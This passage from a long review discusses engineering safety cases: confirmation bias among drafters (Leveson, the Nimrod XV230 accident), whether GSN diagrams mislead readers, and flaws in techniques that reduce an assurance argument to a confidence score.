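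"Wishful thinking" was also excluded, on the grounds that drafters would rarely argue openly that a system is safe because they want it to be. That is true of what they write, but their wishes could still affect which tests they mention.

### Planned trials and later audits

Greenwell and colleagues planned controlled trials of whether their taxonomy helps. Students and professional engineers would review safety arguments and mark the fallacious ones, and the team would compare the scores of experimental and control groups. No results from these trials seem to have been published. An earlier report with the same title (Greenwell, Holloway and Knight, 2005) had applied a version of the taxonomy to the three safety cases from the study. This was a useful demonstration, but it could not show that other reviewers would find more fallacies in new cases.

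Later authors describe the same lack of evidence. Graydon surveyed twenty papers proposing to put safety arguments into formal logic. He wrote that nobody knew how well human reviewers spot formal fallacies, and he outlined experiments to find out. *Safety Cases*, by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, reports very little research on whether safety case methods work and lists several obstacles, including a lack of public examples, controlled studies and funding. All three work at the University of York, where GSN originated, so they have no obvious reason to understate the evidence. Other researchers have worked on preventing a single fallacy, as Ul Muram, Gallina and Gómez Rodríguez do in *Preventing Omission of Key Evidence Fallacy in Process-based Argumentations*.

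Nobody seems to have repeated the 2006 count on a new set of safety cases. The closest later work is by Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*. They searched two decades of publications for safety arguments with defeaters, which are recorded reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. Many of the papers they found contained part of a safety case but no defeaters. They ended up with six safety arguments from ten papers, including their own work on small drones.

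They sorted the defeaters into seven categories, only one of which consists of logical fallacies. For that category they borrowed terms from Greenwell and colleagues but returned to the three-part arrangement that the 2006 paper had rejected. The other six cover problems such as changed operating conditions, poor evidence and missing requirements. In one example, a drone's maker claims that the wind is within safe limits, but the tests that set those limits did not include turbulent wind. A reviewer could miss this omission even after checking every inference in the diagram.

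Gohar and colleagues mostly collected doubts that others had already written down. They did not count fallacies per case or compare GSN with prose, so their survey cannot show whether structured cases contain more flaws or fewer. They include a category for malicious acts, but illustrate it with an attacker who jams a drone's radio rather than a drafter who misleads an assessor. They leave it to future work to test with users whether their taxonomy helps.

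## Confirmation bias in the people who write the case

Confirmation bias, the tendency to seek, notice and trust what supports a conclusion already held, can lead an honest engineer to leave a failed test out of a safety case. SCSC's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), from the working group that maintains the GSN standard, concedes that critics who call these cases biased may well be right. It describes the desire to write favourable ones as "now deep-rooted".

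### From the top claim down to the evidence

Many drafters build GSN arguments with Kelly's six-step method, which Richard Hawkins summarises in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025). The drafter states a claim, defines its terms, chooses a strategy for supporting it and sets out the basis for that strategy. In the fifth step, the drafter writes the smaller claims that the strategy requires and returns to step one for each. The drafter repeats this until evidence can support every claim directly, then cites that evidence in the sixth step.

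The drafter writes the top claim first, then asks at each level what would support the claim above. Suppose the goal "The pump stops before it delivers an overdose" still has nothing beneath it. An engineer finds two test reports in the files, one in which the pump stopped in time and another in which it stopped late because the battery was weak. The engineer can complete the branch by citing the first report as evidence, but a core GSN diagram has no obvious place for the second.

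The engineer may also accept the first report at face value but search the second for signs of a faulty sensor. SCSC calls this disconfirmation bias. A related problem, conservatism bias, can appear after the pump goes on sale. A drafter who has spent years on the case may dismiss a growing number of failures in use because they contradict an earlier calculation.

If a drafter looks through analyses until one comes out well, that result can be almost useless as evidence. Suppose the maker has five independent analyses, each with a 90% chance of a favourable result if the pump is safe and a 30% chance if it is unsafe. If the drafter picks one analysis in advance, a favourable result is three times as likely with a safe pump as with an unsafe one. If the drafter instead goes through all five until one is favourable, the chance of finding one is almost 100% with a safe pump and about 83% (1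 − 0.7⁵) with an unsafe one, so a favourable result is only about 1.2 times as likely with a safe pump. An assessor who sees only the cited analysis cannot tell whether the drafter picked it in advance or searched until it turned up.

Starting from a claim isn't necessarily a mistake. Scientists also start from hypotheses, and Hawkins insists that stating the top claim means "setting out to assess" it rather than assuming it is true. A branch with nothing beneath it can prompt a test that nobody had thought of. The problem arises when writers treat the branch as finished as soon as they have attached favourable evidence to it.

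### Leveson's criticism

Nancy Leveson, an engineering professor at MIT, is the best-known critic of safety cases. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she uses the term only for an argument for why a system is safe, so the definition itself sets the conclusion the writer must argue for. SCSC's guidance shows that several official British definitions also ask for a case that the system is safe.

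By Hawkins's account, Leveson thinks that drafters who presume a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and tend to ignore evidence that it isn't. She also objects that they often start work after the design is finished, and that the job turns into producing a document. These problems make each other worse. Once a company has built the system, an unfavourable conclusion may mean an expensive redesign, which puts more pressure on the drafter to find a favourable one. In MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, Leveson describes a "Paperwork Culture" in which employees spend their time writing elaborate safety arguments and do little to make the system safe. Her remedy, which SCSC quotes, is for certification to focus on trying to show that the system is unsafe.

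Leveson (2014) went further in *NYTimes*, an early 2014 thread on a mailing list for safety engineers. She argued that following a required process "is not subject to confirmation bias", because the developer does not choose what to tell the regulator. She also said that some American companies favoured safety cases because they hoped to escape rigorous procedural standards and "write anything they want". She based this on calls from officials, lawyers and engineers, which are not enough to establish how common the motive was.

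### Would another kind of regulation avoid it?

Leveson was answering Les Chambers, who had written the safety case for part of an underground railway. Chambers agreed that confirmation bias was a problem but thought it affected every kind of regulation in which a developer gives evidence to a regulator. A company can hold a required review, file "beautiful paperwork" and learn nothing from it.

Leveson's claim seems too strong. Requiring the pump's maker to submit every test run would expose an earlier run that had ended in a serious failure, which is an advantage over letting the maker choose which runs to submit. But unless the rule also fixed the test conditions, an engineer who expects the pump to pass could follow it and still test under gentle conditions. If the rule did fix them, whoever decided which conditions mattered could also be biased.

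Peter Ladkin, who taught logical reasoning at Bielefeld University, doubted that "confirmation bias" was the right name for Leveson's worry. In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, Ladkin (2014) used the term more narrowly, for cases where someone acts on a belief, finds that events seem to fit it, and believes it more firmly as a result. His example was a vicar who races downhill on a bicycle with poor brakes every Sunday and has not yet met a car. Ladkin thought the real danger was that people would accept a long argument because dedicated people had worked hard on it, or because they themselves could not follow half of it.

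He also thought it was hard to call a belief biased if it turned out to be true. That test may be fair in hindsight, but assessors have to decide before anyone knows whether the system is safe. For them, it matters more whether the drafter would have reached a different conclusion about an unsafe system.

The bias might also spread to assessors. In the *NYTimes* thread, Andrew Rae summarised Leveson as saying that safety cases lead regulators to adopt the presenter's mindset when they should be adversaries. Ladkin asked why the people who approve civil aircraft under a different system did not suffer from the same bias "in spades". He later said he knew of companies that presented the same case for the same equipment under both systems, and that he saw no systematic bias in how assessors approached either. Ladkin worked closely with assessors, so his testimony is useful, but an outsider might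 also see no difference if assessors were equally biased under both systems.

Tracy White (2014), in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, made the different point that setting out to argue for a claim is not the same as being biased towards it. White had once expected to argue that an emergency door release made a passenger train safer, with good reason, since an official inquiry into the Waterfall rail accident had recommended the device. But the evidence showed that the device increased the risk and that removing or disabling it would make the train safer overall. White thought that ignoring such evidence would simply have been dishonest under either kind of regulation.

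The example shows that a drafter can start with a favourable claim and still abandon it. It cannot show how often this happens, because drafters who failed to overcome their bias would probably not know it and so could not report it. White's answer also treats the problem as one of honesty, whereas SCSC stresses that cognitive biases are unintentional. A drafter who stops looking after the first good test report may miss a bad one without meaning to.

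Leveson's complaint about timing has been less well received. In *Safety Cases*, Habli and colleagues dismiss the idea that engineers only write safety cases at the end of development, though they accept confirmation bias as a credible concern. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* calls most of Leveson's conclusions sensible but says that experienced practitioners already understand them and that mature regimes such as Britain's have mostly acted on them. If so, they had not done enough by 2021, when SCSC still found the habit deep-rooted. Starting early doesn't remove the bias either. SCSC notes that drafters often write claims before any evidence exists and then plan work to support them, and it warns that without critical review such claims can become self-fulfilling prophecies.

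### Nimrod XV230

One notorious British safety case covered the Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft that the RAF had flown for decades. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave led the inquiry. His speech to the nuclear industry, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), attributes the fire to fuel that leaked onto a hot pipe. Poor design and modifications had created this risk long before, and fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s had not alarmed anyone.

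This is close to confirmation bias in Ladkin's narrow sense. Like the vicar, the people responsible for the Nimrod had taken a risk many times without disaster, and the leaks had come to seem normal.

The 2004–05 safety case was a chance to look again. The Ministry of Defence outsourced it entirely to the aircraft's original manufacturers, who charged several hundred thousand pounds. The crews and engineers at the Nimrod's home base, RAF Kinloss, had no part in it, and very few knew it existed. The drafters did not address the lack of a fire suppression system in the part of the aircraft where fuel and hot pipes were close together. According to Haddon-Cave, 40% of the risks were "not closed off or mitigated properly", including the one that destroyed XV230. The drafters still concluded that the aircraft was safe, and officials signed off the case during a PowerPoint presentation.

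Haddon-Cave lists "prior assumptions of safety" among the faults of military safety cases. The belief that the Nimrod was safe persisted despite so many open risks that it cannot have depended much on the analysis of those risks. The Nimrod case also had problems other than bias. Haddon-Cave's original report, which Hawkins quotes, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" and "riddled with errors". Haste, poor knowledge of the aircraft or a wish to please the customer could also explain why its drafters missed the danger, and we cannot tell from the accident alone how much each contributed.

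In the speech, Haddon-Cave complains about outsized GSN charts in military safety cases generally. He warns that the notation can become a self-fulfilling prophecy because it is ultimately meant to prove that the equipment is safe. He does not say whether the Nimrod safety case was drafted using GSN.

Oddly, he describes that goal as the top of a "fault-tree analysis", which is a different technique. A fault tree also works downwards from a statement, but the statement describes an accident or failure, and the engineer looks for its possible causes. Someone who began with "Fire in the lower fuselage" would have to look for sources of fuel and heat. An engineer can still overlook a cause, but is at least looking for ways the system could fail. This suggests that working from the top down encourages bias less than putting the desired conclusion at the top does.

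Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "Risk Cases", so that people would think about managing risk rather than assume safety. He recommended that the armed services or their regulator write them, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft, and that the documents be short and easy to understand. He also warned users of GSN and CAE, in a recommendation that SCSC quotes, to avoid assuming the conclusion or merely looking for evidence to support it.

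Involving the crews is probably the most useful of these changes for reducing bias, because they know things about the aircraft that are not in the design documents and have the strongest personal interest in finding out that it is dangerous. Bringing the work in-house is less certain to help, because the armed services also want their aircraft to fly.

Renaming the document matters only if its main claim changes too. Haddon-Cave endorses McDermid and Kelly's suggestion that a case should argue "the risks are controlled" instead of "the system is safe". The new claim is still favourable, and a drafter could collect supporting evidence for it in the same way. More valuably, they suggest that the case should also identify risks that are not yet under control. Kelly uses the term "apologetic safety case", which Haddon-Cave repeats, for the opposite habit of admitting that something doesn't work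 as intended and then explaining why this is acceptable, because nobody wants to pay for a redesign.

### Hobbs's experiment

If GSN itself encourages confirmation bias, drafters should write more one-sided arguments with it than without it. Chris Hobbs, an engineer at the software company BlackBerry QNX, ran a related experiment to determine whether the notation a drafter uses influences the structure of the argument (*Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, 2015). The published abstract does not give the number of participants, the notations compared or the results.

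Four years later, Hobbs (2019) wrote in *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* that there was "some evidence" that GSN leads to confirmation bias, but he cited only his own earlier paper for this. He used the Nimrod safety case to illustrate the danger of setting out to argue that a system is safe, but that case is evidence against GSN only if its drafters used GSN. By then QNX, his company, had started asking its engineers to argue against the safety of their own product, so Hobbs was also explaining why it had changed its method.

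A difference in structure would not establish bias, because drafters using GSN might split claims into more levels than drafters using another notation and still report just as many unfavourable facts. A more direct experiment would give every participant the same file of evidence, with a few bad test results among the good ones. Half would write the case in GSN and half in prose, and the researchers would count how many of the bad results appeared in each group's cases. Until someone does this, the claim that GSN makes drafters more biased remains plausible but poorly supported.

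### Safety cases with no licence at stake

Researchers can also study the problem in safety cases whose drafters do not need anyone's approval. *What can Safety Cases offer for patient safety* (Liberati, Martin and colleagues, 2023) examined a programme that ran at nine British hospital sites between 2011 and 2016. Teams of hospital staff wrote safety cases for parts of their own work, such as prescribing drugs to patients after an emergency admission. The main readers were the hospitals' own senior leaders, and no regulator used the cases to grant or refuse a licence. The study drew on 143 interviews and an analysis of 13 of the finished cases.

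None of the 13 cases contained an unambiguous claim of safety backed by a strong argument. The drafters of one reported 99 ways the process could fail and said it needed a radical redesign. Another team told its hospital's board that its processes were unsafe. Several teams hoped that describing the risks they could not fix would bring attention and money.

The contrast with the Nimrod suggests that a safety case does not have to end in reassurance if its drafters gain nothing from reassuring people. But there are other possible explanations. Many of the dangers, such as a shortage of staff, were beyond the teams' control, so an honest drafter could not have claimed to have dealt with them. The teams were also new to safety cases and found them hard to write. Some listed project activities where a safety claim should have been, which looks more like uncertainty about the format than a decision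 to be candid.

These teams could also have a reason to emphasise danger, because an alarming case might attract funding. One senior leader worried about money going to "a wheel that has been made very squeaky" while worse problems elsewhere went unfunded. Removing the licence may therefore have changed which conclusion benefited the drafter, without making the drafter neutral.

In the study by Liberati and colleagues, the safety case also did not stop selective reporting. At one meeting, an observer noted that staff had not written down some changes they wanted because they thought them impossible. Some teams also claimed improvements that statistical checks did not always support. The study did not compare notations and was not designed to measure bias, so it is better evidence of what drafters want from a case than of how GSN or CAE affects drafters.

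### Changing how drafters work

SCSC's guidance first proposes defining an assurance case as a document that covers both the "safe" and "unsafe" characteristics of a system "without bias". Under this definition, a well-made case succeeds even if it shows that the system is not ready. The group also considers using two cases, one for safety and one against, as in a court. It thinks either arrangement could work, provided that whoever is responsible for the system has to consider both sides.

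The group does not fully accept Leveson's proposal, because looking only for evidence of danger could produce a negative bias. That concern is reasonable when applied to the final decision, but less persuasive when applied to the search for evidence, because a company that wants to sell its product already has people looking for evidence of safety. The two errors also have different consequences, since undue pessimism can delay a useful device and undue optimism can put a lethal one into use.

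SCSC advises leaders to welcome reports of hazards, drafters to look for counter-evidence and include it, and people in meetings to ask "Why am I wrong?" rather than "Am I right?" Asking "Why am I wrong?" could help with the pump's weak battery, since a colleague who knows about the late stop is more likely to mention it when asked for problems. But the guidance offers no evidence that these habits work in safety cases. It also cites the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's view that the best people can do is recognise situations where mistakes are likely and try harder when the stakes are high.

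Hawkins turns similar advice into a procedure. He argues that existing notations are good enough and that engineers need a better process for using them. His drafters follow Kelly's six steps, but after each level of the argument they must look for serious challenges to it and answer each one before continuing. They might rebut the challenge, change the system or the argument, add an argument for having confidence in some part of the case, or arrange checks on how people use the system. Independent reviewers come in later, but Hawkins does not want to leave all the challenges to them, because drafters would then concentrate on the positive side of the argument and the design might be finished before anyone found a problem.

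He demonstrates the method on an insulin pump. The first version of the safety argument covers three hazards from the hazard log: low blood sugar, high blood sugar, and infection. At the first pause, the drafter asks whether the log might be incomplete and learns from experience with earlier pumps that some patients have allergic reactions to the materials. The drafter adds this hazard to the log and a matching goal to the argument.

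To address the wider worry that the log is incomplete, Hawkins proposes arguing that qualified people identified hazards through a rigorous, well-defined process and that others reviewed it thoroughly. But the drafter could probably have said the same about the log before anyone noticed that allergic reactions were missing. Hawkins also proposes a system for users to report new hazards, which is a better safeguard but works only once patients are using the pump.

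The method also relies on drafters to challenge their own work and decide which challenges are significant enough to pursue. Someone who is convinced that the battery is reliable may pause as instructed, think of several problems with the user manual and never consider the battery. Hawkins presents the pump as an illustration and does not test whether drafters who use his method find more problems than those who don't. A test would also have to check whether they found the problems that mattered.

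## How diagrams and confidence scores affect readers

Habli and Kelly (2007) of York, where GSN was developed, warned in *Safety Case Depictions vs. Safety Cases* that a structured diagram can create the illusion of a strong safety case. They separated three things that are easy to confuse: the safety case itself, which is the reasoning about why the system is acceptably safe; the diagram that depicts this reasoning; and the report that contains the diagram and fills in the detail. They warned that these three may not match.

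Suppose the infusion pump's engineers know that it stops late on a weak battery, and accept this because nurses are supposed to keep it plugged in. The written report may mention the nurses in a long chapter on power supply, while the diagram shows only the goal "The pump stops before it delivers an overdose" and a favourable test report. Anyone who reads only the diagram sees a finished branch and does not learn that the pump's safety depends on nurses keeping it plugged in.

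The risk of a diagram misleading readers probably depends on where it appears. According to Habli and Kelly, it may open the report as a summary, set the order of the chapters or sit in an appendix. A misleading diagram seems most dangerous as a summary, because a busy reader may read no further. Putting it in an appendix avoids that problem, but fewer people may then check the argument.

Assessors may struggle to see through the illusion. Habli and colleagues cite a 2008 newsletter article by Kelly, *Are safety cases working*, on the imbalance in skills between the developers who write safety cases and the people who assess them. An assessor who has trouble judging the engineering may well rely on how orderly the diagram looks. But Habli and Kelly described the illusion only as a potential danger. Confirming it would require evidence that readers trust a flawed argument more, or miss more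 of its flaws, when they see it as a diagram.

### Diagrams compared with text

Michael Holloway of NASA, who had helped compile the 2006 list of fallacies, found GSN diagrams hard to use and suspected that other people who prefer words did too. In *Safety Case Notations* (2008), he rewrote a small GSN argument about a control system with three hazards in five text formats: ordinary prose, prose with each claim and piece of evidence labelled, an indented outline, a two-column proof like those in school geometry, and a nested list in the style of the programming language LISP.

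The versions make different amounts of the reasoning explicit. In the prose, the system's main protection software "was developed to the required IL 4", an integrity level that sets how strict the development process must be. The word "required" implies, without argument, that level 4 is right for this software. In the outline, Holloway drops the word and claims only that the developers worked to level 4. The two-column proof needs a reason for every line, so Holloway had to state separately that the software's hazards call for level 4, a claim an assessor could challenge directly. The proof is a table with no boxes or arrows, which suggests that some of the benefit people attribute to diagrams comes from having to state each step.

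In one place, Holloway's prose version also has "identified" where the other versions have "eliminated", so it claims that all identified hazards "have been identified or sufficiently mitigated". That is true of any list of hazards, even if none has been eliminated or mitigated. One slip proves little, but it is easy to miss in a fluent paragraph.

Holloway did not test the formats on readers. He noted that anyone designing a fair experiment would have to decide who the audience was, and whether failing to convince people of a true claim is worse than convincing them of a false one. He thought this difficulty was probably why nobody seemed to have run one by then. He guessed that text would eventually become the main format, with diagrams in a supporting role, as in law and philosophy.

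For *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018), Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues invited 45 people who work with safety cases to say what they thought of them. They interviewed the nine who agreed, including two software developers, two safety analysts and two assessors from an American federal agency. The participants then rated the importance of the benefits and problems that had come up, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely).

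Seven of the nine said the clear structure of safety cases helps developers and assessors communicate, a benefit that scored 3.86 on average. Four said the diagrams are easy to understand and engage with, but that benefit scored only 3.14, the lowest of the four listed benefits. The problem they rated most important was navigating and understanding large safety cases, especially as diagrams. Five recommended adding text and tables. One analyst uses GSN only "in small amounts" and explains each diagram in the surrounding text.

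One of the federal assessors said that the graphs are "really easy to understand from a high level". This helps someone who needs an overview, but many of the flaws in earlier sections, such as a missing hazard or gentle test conditions, would not show at that level. Readers misled by a diagram would also report that it was easy to understand. Interviews can't distinguish them from readers who understood it correctly, because interviews record what people think of a format, not how many mistakes they catch with it. The nine interviewees were also volunteers, recruited through personal contacts and safety conferences, so they may like safety cases more than most engineers do.

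Some participants also worried that the format lets manufacturers overlook or omit aspects of safety. Cheng and colleagues connect this worry to confirmation bias and conflicts of interest.

Habli and colleagues found little research. The main evaluation, a 2017 review for NASA by Rinehart and others, also relied on interviews with practitioners, along with published literature. Habli and colleagues conclude from practitioners' enthusiasm that, even in the worst case, producing safety cases gives engineers the impression that safety cases are valuable. In that case, engineers would be mistaken about the whole method, and their opinions would be poor evidence of whether it works.

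Researchers have sketched a study that would compare a GSN safety case with a table of hazards and with the standard paperwork for aircraft software. It would first test whether engineers understood the software's dangers better, then count safety incidents over five years. One hypothesis is that a clearer argument makes little difference for a familiar system, such as wheel brakes, but reduces incidents for a new one, such as an aircraft that taxis itself. The researchers also allow that too much rigour could hide the uncertainties that are hardest to formalise. They admit the study would be expensive and think close observation of single projects is more practical. Researchers in medicine and intelligence analysis have gone further in testing their own structured formats.

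### From evidence to a single number

Some researchers want to attach numbers to the diagram. An assessor judges how likely each of the lowest claims is to be true, given its evidence. A formula then combines these judgements, one level at a time, into a confidence score for the top claim.

The simplest formula scores a claim by multiplying the probabilities of the claims beneath it. It applies when the claim is true only if all of those claims are true, and they are independent. Suppose the pump's safety case rests on ten claims, one for each hazard the maker says it has controlled, and an assessor is 99% confident in each. The score for the top claim is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90.

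The drafter now redraws the diagram with two claims, "All drug-delivery hazards are controlled" and "All electrical hazards are controlled", each covering five of the original hazards. If the assessor gives each claim 99%, the score is 0.99², or about 0.98. The doubt has fallen from about 10% to 2%, although the pump and the evidence are the same.

Each new claim covers five hazards, so an assessor who was 99% confident about each hazard should be only about 95% confident (0.99⁵) about the group. Multiplying the scores for the two groups gives 0.90 again. The result rises only if the assessor gives a five-hazard claim the same score as a single-hazard claim, which is easy to do when both appear in boxes of the same size.

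Some evidence suggests that people do not rate arguments precisely enough to make fine distinctions in confidence. Cyra and Górski asked 31 master's students to judge how strongly given premises supported a conclusion, using a five-point confidence scale. When the same student rated the same conclusion twice, the ratings typically differed by 0.6 to 1.0 points, depending on the type of argument. Someone whose ratings vary that much is unlikely to distinguish 99% from 95% reliably. However, the students were not professional assessors, and the experiment did not test redrawn diagrams.

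Other formulas are designed to represent more than one kind of doubt. Methods based on Dempster–Shafer theory, a mathematical theory of evidence, separate disbelief from uncertainty, so an assessor can record whether a test result counts against the claim or just provides little information about it. Bayesian belief networks let one item affect several others. For example, if the pump's testers worked from a mistaken specification, every test could be wrong in the same way. A network can include this shared cause, but a GSN diagram does not show it because its arrows only connect claims to their support.

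### NASA's counterexamples

Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve published techniques for producing confidence scores. Most of the inventors had supported their technique with a worked example that gave a plausible result. Graydon and Holloway reproduced the examples where they could, then altered them to see whether the scores still made sense. They kept the original weights and formulas wherever possible so that nobody could accuse them of misusing a technique.

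They found implausible results for nine of the twelve techniques. Two of the others had no worked example they could reproduce, and the third's example was unsuitable for altering. These results show that a plausible example is poor evidence that a technique is reliable. Nine out of twelve is not an error rate, though, because they were looking for cases that would fail.

Ayoub and colleagues' technique uses Dempster–Shafer theory to calculate how far the evidence is sufficient for each claim. In one test, Graydon and Holloway extended the technique's example to 21 hazards. With good evidence for all of them, the top claim scored 0.801. They then made the evidence for one hazard almost worthless, and the score fell only to 0.765. Finally, they redrew the argument by merging 19 of the well-supported hazards into one, without changing the system or the evidence, and the score fell to 0.079.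 This changed the case from acceptable to unacceptable by the technique's own comparison of belief with uncertainty.

Splitting boxes raises the score under this formula because 19 good branches outweigh a bad one, whereas merging them raised it under the multiplication rule. A drafter who knows which formula the assessor will use can therefore choose the layout that scores higher. Graydon and Holloway found three techniques whose results depended in this way on how hazards were divided. In six techniques, good evidence for one claim could mask missing or contrary evidence, sometimes for a different claim.

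Two other counterexamples concern the hazard log. One uses a technique by Zhao and colleagues, whose original example gave 85% confidence that the list of hazards was complete and 89.5% confidence that the system was safe. When Graydon and Holloway cut confidence in the list's completeness to 0.1%, confidence in safety fell only to 86.4%. An assessor who was almost certain the pump's hazard log had gaps would still see a reassuring score.

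A technique by Nair and colleagues uses a questionnaire to rate the log itself. Its questions include whether the person who checked the log is independent of the person who wrote it, whether attendance at the hazard workshops was recorded, and whether information on the staff's competence is available. Graydon and Holloway imagined one engineer writing the log and another checking it, both with long records of incompetence. Every answer could still be a confident yes, because a record of incompetence is information about competence, and the technique could then rate the log as highly trustworthy.

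The model in the SERENE project's manual recorded how often a system fails separately from how serious its failures are. It therefore could not distinguish a system whose frequent failures are trivial from one whose frequent failures are catastrophic. Graydon and Holloway built two such systems, one at least 100,000 times as risky as the other, and the model gave them identical safety ratings.

Some researchers proposed methods to correct readers' biases. Ayoub and colleagues ask the assessor to rate both how sufficient and how insufficient each item of evidence is, and reported from preliminary experience that this reduced confirmation bias. The second rating may well prompt a useful doubt. But their formula could then obscure that doubt when combining it with the other branches, as the example with 21 hazards showed. Nair and colleagues surveyed 21 safety experts about their own approach;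 13 agreed that it would lead to more accurate assessments and eight were neutral. As Graydon and Holloway point out, people's opinions about accuracy are weak evidence of it, especially if they want to please the researcher.

Graydon and Holloway also feared that a number would look more precise than the judgements behind it, so readers would trust it more than a verbal assessment of the same quality. They did not test this on readers. Few of the techniques include guidance on what an assessor should do with the number, so a score of 80% might mean that the pump is ready for sale or that it needs years more work.

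Words can mislead decision-makers too. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the Bay of Pigs invasion, where people interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the invasion's failure. They also accept that numbers can do harm, as when managers relied on optimistic risk figures before the Challenger disaster despite their engineers' concerns about the shuttle's seals.

### Two replies to the counterexamples

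In *A probabilistic model of belief in safety cases*, Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina (2021) tried to fix the calculation. They thought some of the implausible scores arose because earlier methods gave credit for the chance that a conclusion is true even though a premise is false. Their method calculates only the lowest belief that the premises justify, and it requires the GSN diagram to pass additional checks. They report sensible results on Graydon and Holloway's altered examples. Using a lower limit should stop strong branches from outweighing a weak one, but if the premises are independent, it works much like multiplying their scores, so merging boxes could still raise the result.

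Bloomfield and Rushby previously recommended multiplying confidences, or adding up doubts when claims might be correlated. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (December 2025), they advise against both for general use, because the scores shrink at every level and hardly reflect the actual argument. In their new method, the formula depends on why a claim has several sub-claims.

The table applies their formulas to three sub-claims with confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8.

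| How the sub-claims relate | Formula | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All must be true, and their relationship is unknown | Add up the doubts and subtract from 1 | 0.55 |
| All must be true, and they are independent | Multiply the confidences | 0.612 |
| Each depends on the ones before it | Multiply 0.9 by conditional confidences of 0.89 and 0.95 | 0.761 |
| Each covers an equal, separate share of the concerns | Take the average | 0.85 |
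| Each covers a separate share, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | Take the weighted average | 0.865 |
| They address the same concerns, and one covers everything the others do | Take the highest | 0.9 |
| They rule out the same concerns in independent ways | Multiply the doubts and subtract from 1 | 0.997 |

Depending on the formula, the remaining doubt ranges from 0.3% to 45%, a factor of 150. The formulas are not interchangeable, and an assessor should be able to reject an unsuitable one. Their results also mean slightly different things, since in the averages each confidence applies only within its own share of the concerns. But someone has to decide which relationship holds, and that decision can matter more than the evidence.

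Sometimes it is clear whether to multiply confidence scores or add up the doubts. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss a safety case by Barrett and colleagues in which the developers of a dangerous AI function promise to take it offline within a week if it becomes unsafe. To do this, they must detect a new kind of cyberattack, update the safety case and then remove the system. Barrett and colleagues put their confidence in the three steps at 48%, 81% and 56%. Each step matters only if the previous ones succeed, so multiplication is correct and gives about 22%. The doubts add up to 115%, so subtracting them from 100% would leave zero confidence.

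Bloomfield and Rushby also allow scoring only after reviewers have looked for challenges to the argument, resolved them, and judged the argument logically sound. In Graydon and Holloway's example with one worthless item of evidence, the reviewers would reject the claim it supports, and the assessment would stop before scoring. Their method multiplies the score by confidence in the side-claims. If the side-claim is that the hazard list is complete and confidence in it is 0.1%, the score falls below 0.1% instead of staying at 86%. This is a clear improvement in handling missing hazards, provided assessors state their confidence in the side-claim honestly.

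### Does the new method resist redrawing?

When confidence scores are averaged, a drafter can no longer raise the overall score by grouping hazards, since ten hazards at 99% average 99% and so do two groups at 99%. But the drafter can raise it by splitting a strong sub-claim into parts. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss a version of Graydon and Holloway's objection in which two sub-claims have confidences of 95% and 50%, which average 72.5%. Splitting the stronger one into ten parts, each at 95%, raises the average to 90.9%.

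They call this example contrived and say that a good argument divides naturally, with confidence in the smaller parts changing to match. If a drafter cut one test campaign into ten, for instance, each small campaign would deserve less confidence than the whole. This is true of tests but not of hazards. A claim about one hazard asserts less than a claim about ten, so there is no reason for confidence in it to fall.

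The weights provide a better defence against redrawing. If each of the original two sub-claims covered half the concerns, then each of the ten new parts should have a weight of 5%, and the weak sub-claim should keep its 50%. The weighted average is then 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 72.5%, the same as before. This works as long as nobody resets the weights when the boxes change. Graydon and Holloway noticed that every published example with weighted hazards gave them equal weights, which is the practice that lets splitting raise the score. An assessor would have to ask where the weights came from, and for a new device there may be little data to support them.

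Averaging may also measure something other than confidence in the claim in the top box. If the maker is only 50% likely to have controlled one of the hazards, it cannot be more than 50% likely to have controlled them all. The 72.5% is better understood as the chance that the pump copes with whichever problem arises. That is useful to know, but a reader could easily mistake it for confidence in a goal such as "All identified hazards are sufficiently mitigated".

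Reviewers would presumably reject a claim with only 50% confidence before anyone calculated a score, but they could accept one with a milder weakness. If 19 of 20 hazard claims have 99% confidence and the last has 80%, the average is 98%, whereas multiplying them gives 66%. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that their new formulas are not very sensitive to one weak claim among many. They suggest keeping the old formulas as a supplement, to draw attention to weak claims and to the number of claims.

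An example from Bloomfield and Rushby shows another way to raise a score by redrawing the diagram. They are 95% confident that testing rules out unreachable code, software that should never run but might. They are 90% confident that static analysis, an automated inspection of the code, rules it out too. If the two methods are independent, the combined confidence is 99.5%. The side-claim that they are independent and diverse enough has 90% confidence, which lowers the final score to about 89.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby take this to mean that diversity adds little when the side-claim is weak. But testing alone would have scored 95%, so a drafter could raise the score by deleting the static analysis and its side-claim. Leaving out favourable evidence should not raise a score. It does here because the formula gives neither method any value if they are not independent, when at least the stronger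 one would still support the claim.

The new method is therefore harder to manipulate than those Graydon and Holloway tested, but it isn't immune. Its main advantage is that the drafter has to state the type of each step, and an assessor can dispute it. Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend recalculating under different assumptions when nobody knows whether sub-claims are correlated. Assessors could similarly test the layout by merging and splitting a few boxes and recalculating the score. A large change would mean that the score depends too much on how the drafter drew the diagram.

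Graydon and Holloway asked for tests with people as well as better formulas. They wanted to know whether different analysts reach similar scores for the same argument, whether acceptable arguments for the same system by different drafters score about the same, and whether systems with high scores have fewer accidents. The two reviewers in the 2006 fallacy study mostly flagged different flaws, so analysts may well score the same argument differently. Bloomfield and Rushby answer the counterexamples with calculations but report no such test. They also acknowledge that practitioners have shown little enthusiasm for numerical methods. Some of the people Diemert and colleagues studied doubted that a nuanced assessment could be "reduced to a number".

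## Trials of structured formats in medicine and intelligence analysis

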